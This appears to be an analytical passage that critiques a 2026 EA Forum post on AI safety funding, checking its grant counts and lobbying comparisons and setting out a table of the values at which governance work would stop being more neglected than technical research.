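*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, argues that political advocacy is much more neglected than research. It cites grants of more than $30 million and nearly $40 million to two research and training organisations, whereas the safety advocacy group with the largest lobbying budget spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. It also counts only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed in its main AI fund for 2025.

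The count of grants was too low. A commenter named five more groups that had each received over $1 million, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The post's author replied that searching the database for the word "policy" had not been a robust method. The author was mainly looking for grants to groups that can lobby without limit, and these five are charities, whose lobbying US law limits.

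The lobbying comparison is stronger, but it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of divisor. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025. If the divisor is the $310,000 alone, another $1 million more than quadruples the resources. In the simple contest model, where the divisor includes both sides' money, another $1 million raises the safety side's chance of winning by only one percentage point. This comparison is rough, because much of the industry's $100 million went to issues other than safety rules, and the $310,000 leaves out all the other safety groups. These flows also change fast. One of the groups the post recommends to donors started with $20 million from Anthropic, more than sixty times the $310,000.

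### What an estimate should report

A claim that governance work is "more neglected" than alignment research is hard to check without knowing the measure and its unit, the growth and depreciation rates of each branch, the date by which the work has to produce results, and the values at which the ranking would reverse. Those last values matter most to a reader who disagrees with one of the assumptions, because they show whether the disagreement changes the ranking.

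The table shows this for the 2025 staff figures, where technical work is 1.5 times as crowded as governance work. Each flip value is calculated by changing one input and holding the others fixed.

| What to report | Value used | Governance stops being the more neglected branch if |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and unit | Effective stock in person-years: 1,950 technical, 1,300 governance | No flip from changing the measure alone |
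| What counts as governance | Model testers count as technical staff | No flip by effective stock; by annual flow, yes, if testers count as governance |
| Annual flow | 604 technical, 500 governance | There are more than about 750 governance staff |
| Growth | 21% technical, 20% governance | Technical staff have grown by more than 36% a year, or governance staff by less than 7% |
| Depreciation | 10% technical, 19% governance | Technical work loses more than 25% a year, or governance work less than 6% |
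| Deadline | Work pays off at once | It has to pay off more than about 4 years later |

The flip value for the deadline is the easiest to reach, since many people fund governance work to influence decisions more than four years away. Governance depreciation also comes close to its flip value, because a branch that spent 60% of its effort on durable rules would lose only about 7% a year. The growth rates are much further from flipping the result. For staff counts to flip it, they would have to be wrong by half for governance but not for technical work, which is possible if the count missed many academics and officials.

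Changing several inputs at once can flip the ranking well before any of them reaches its own limit. With technical depreciation at 15% and governance depreciation at 10%, the stocks are nearly equal, at about 1,680 and 1,670 person-years. Estimators should therefore also report at least one case in which every uncertain input moves against the conclusion by a plausible amount.
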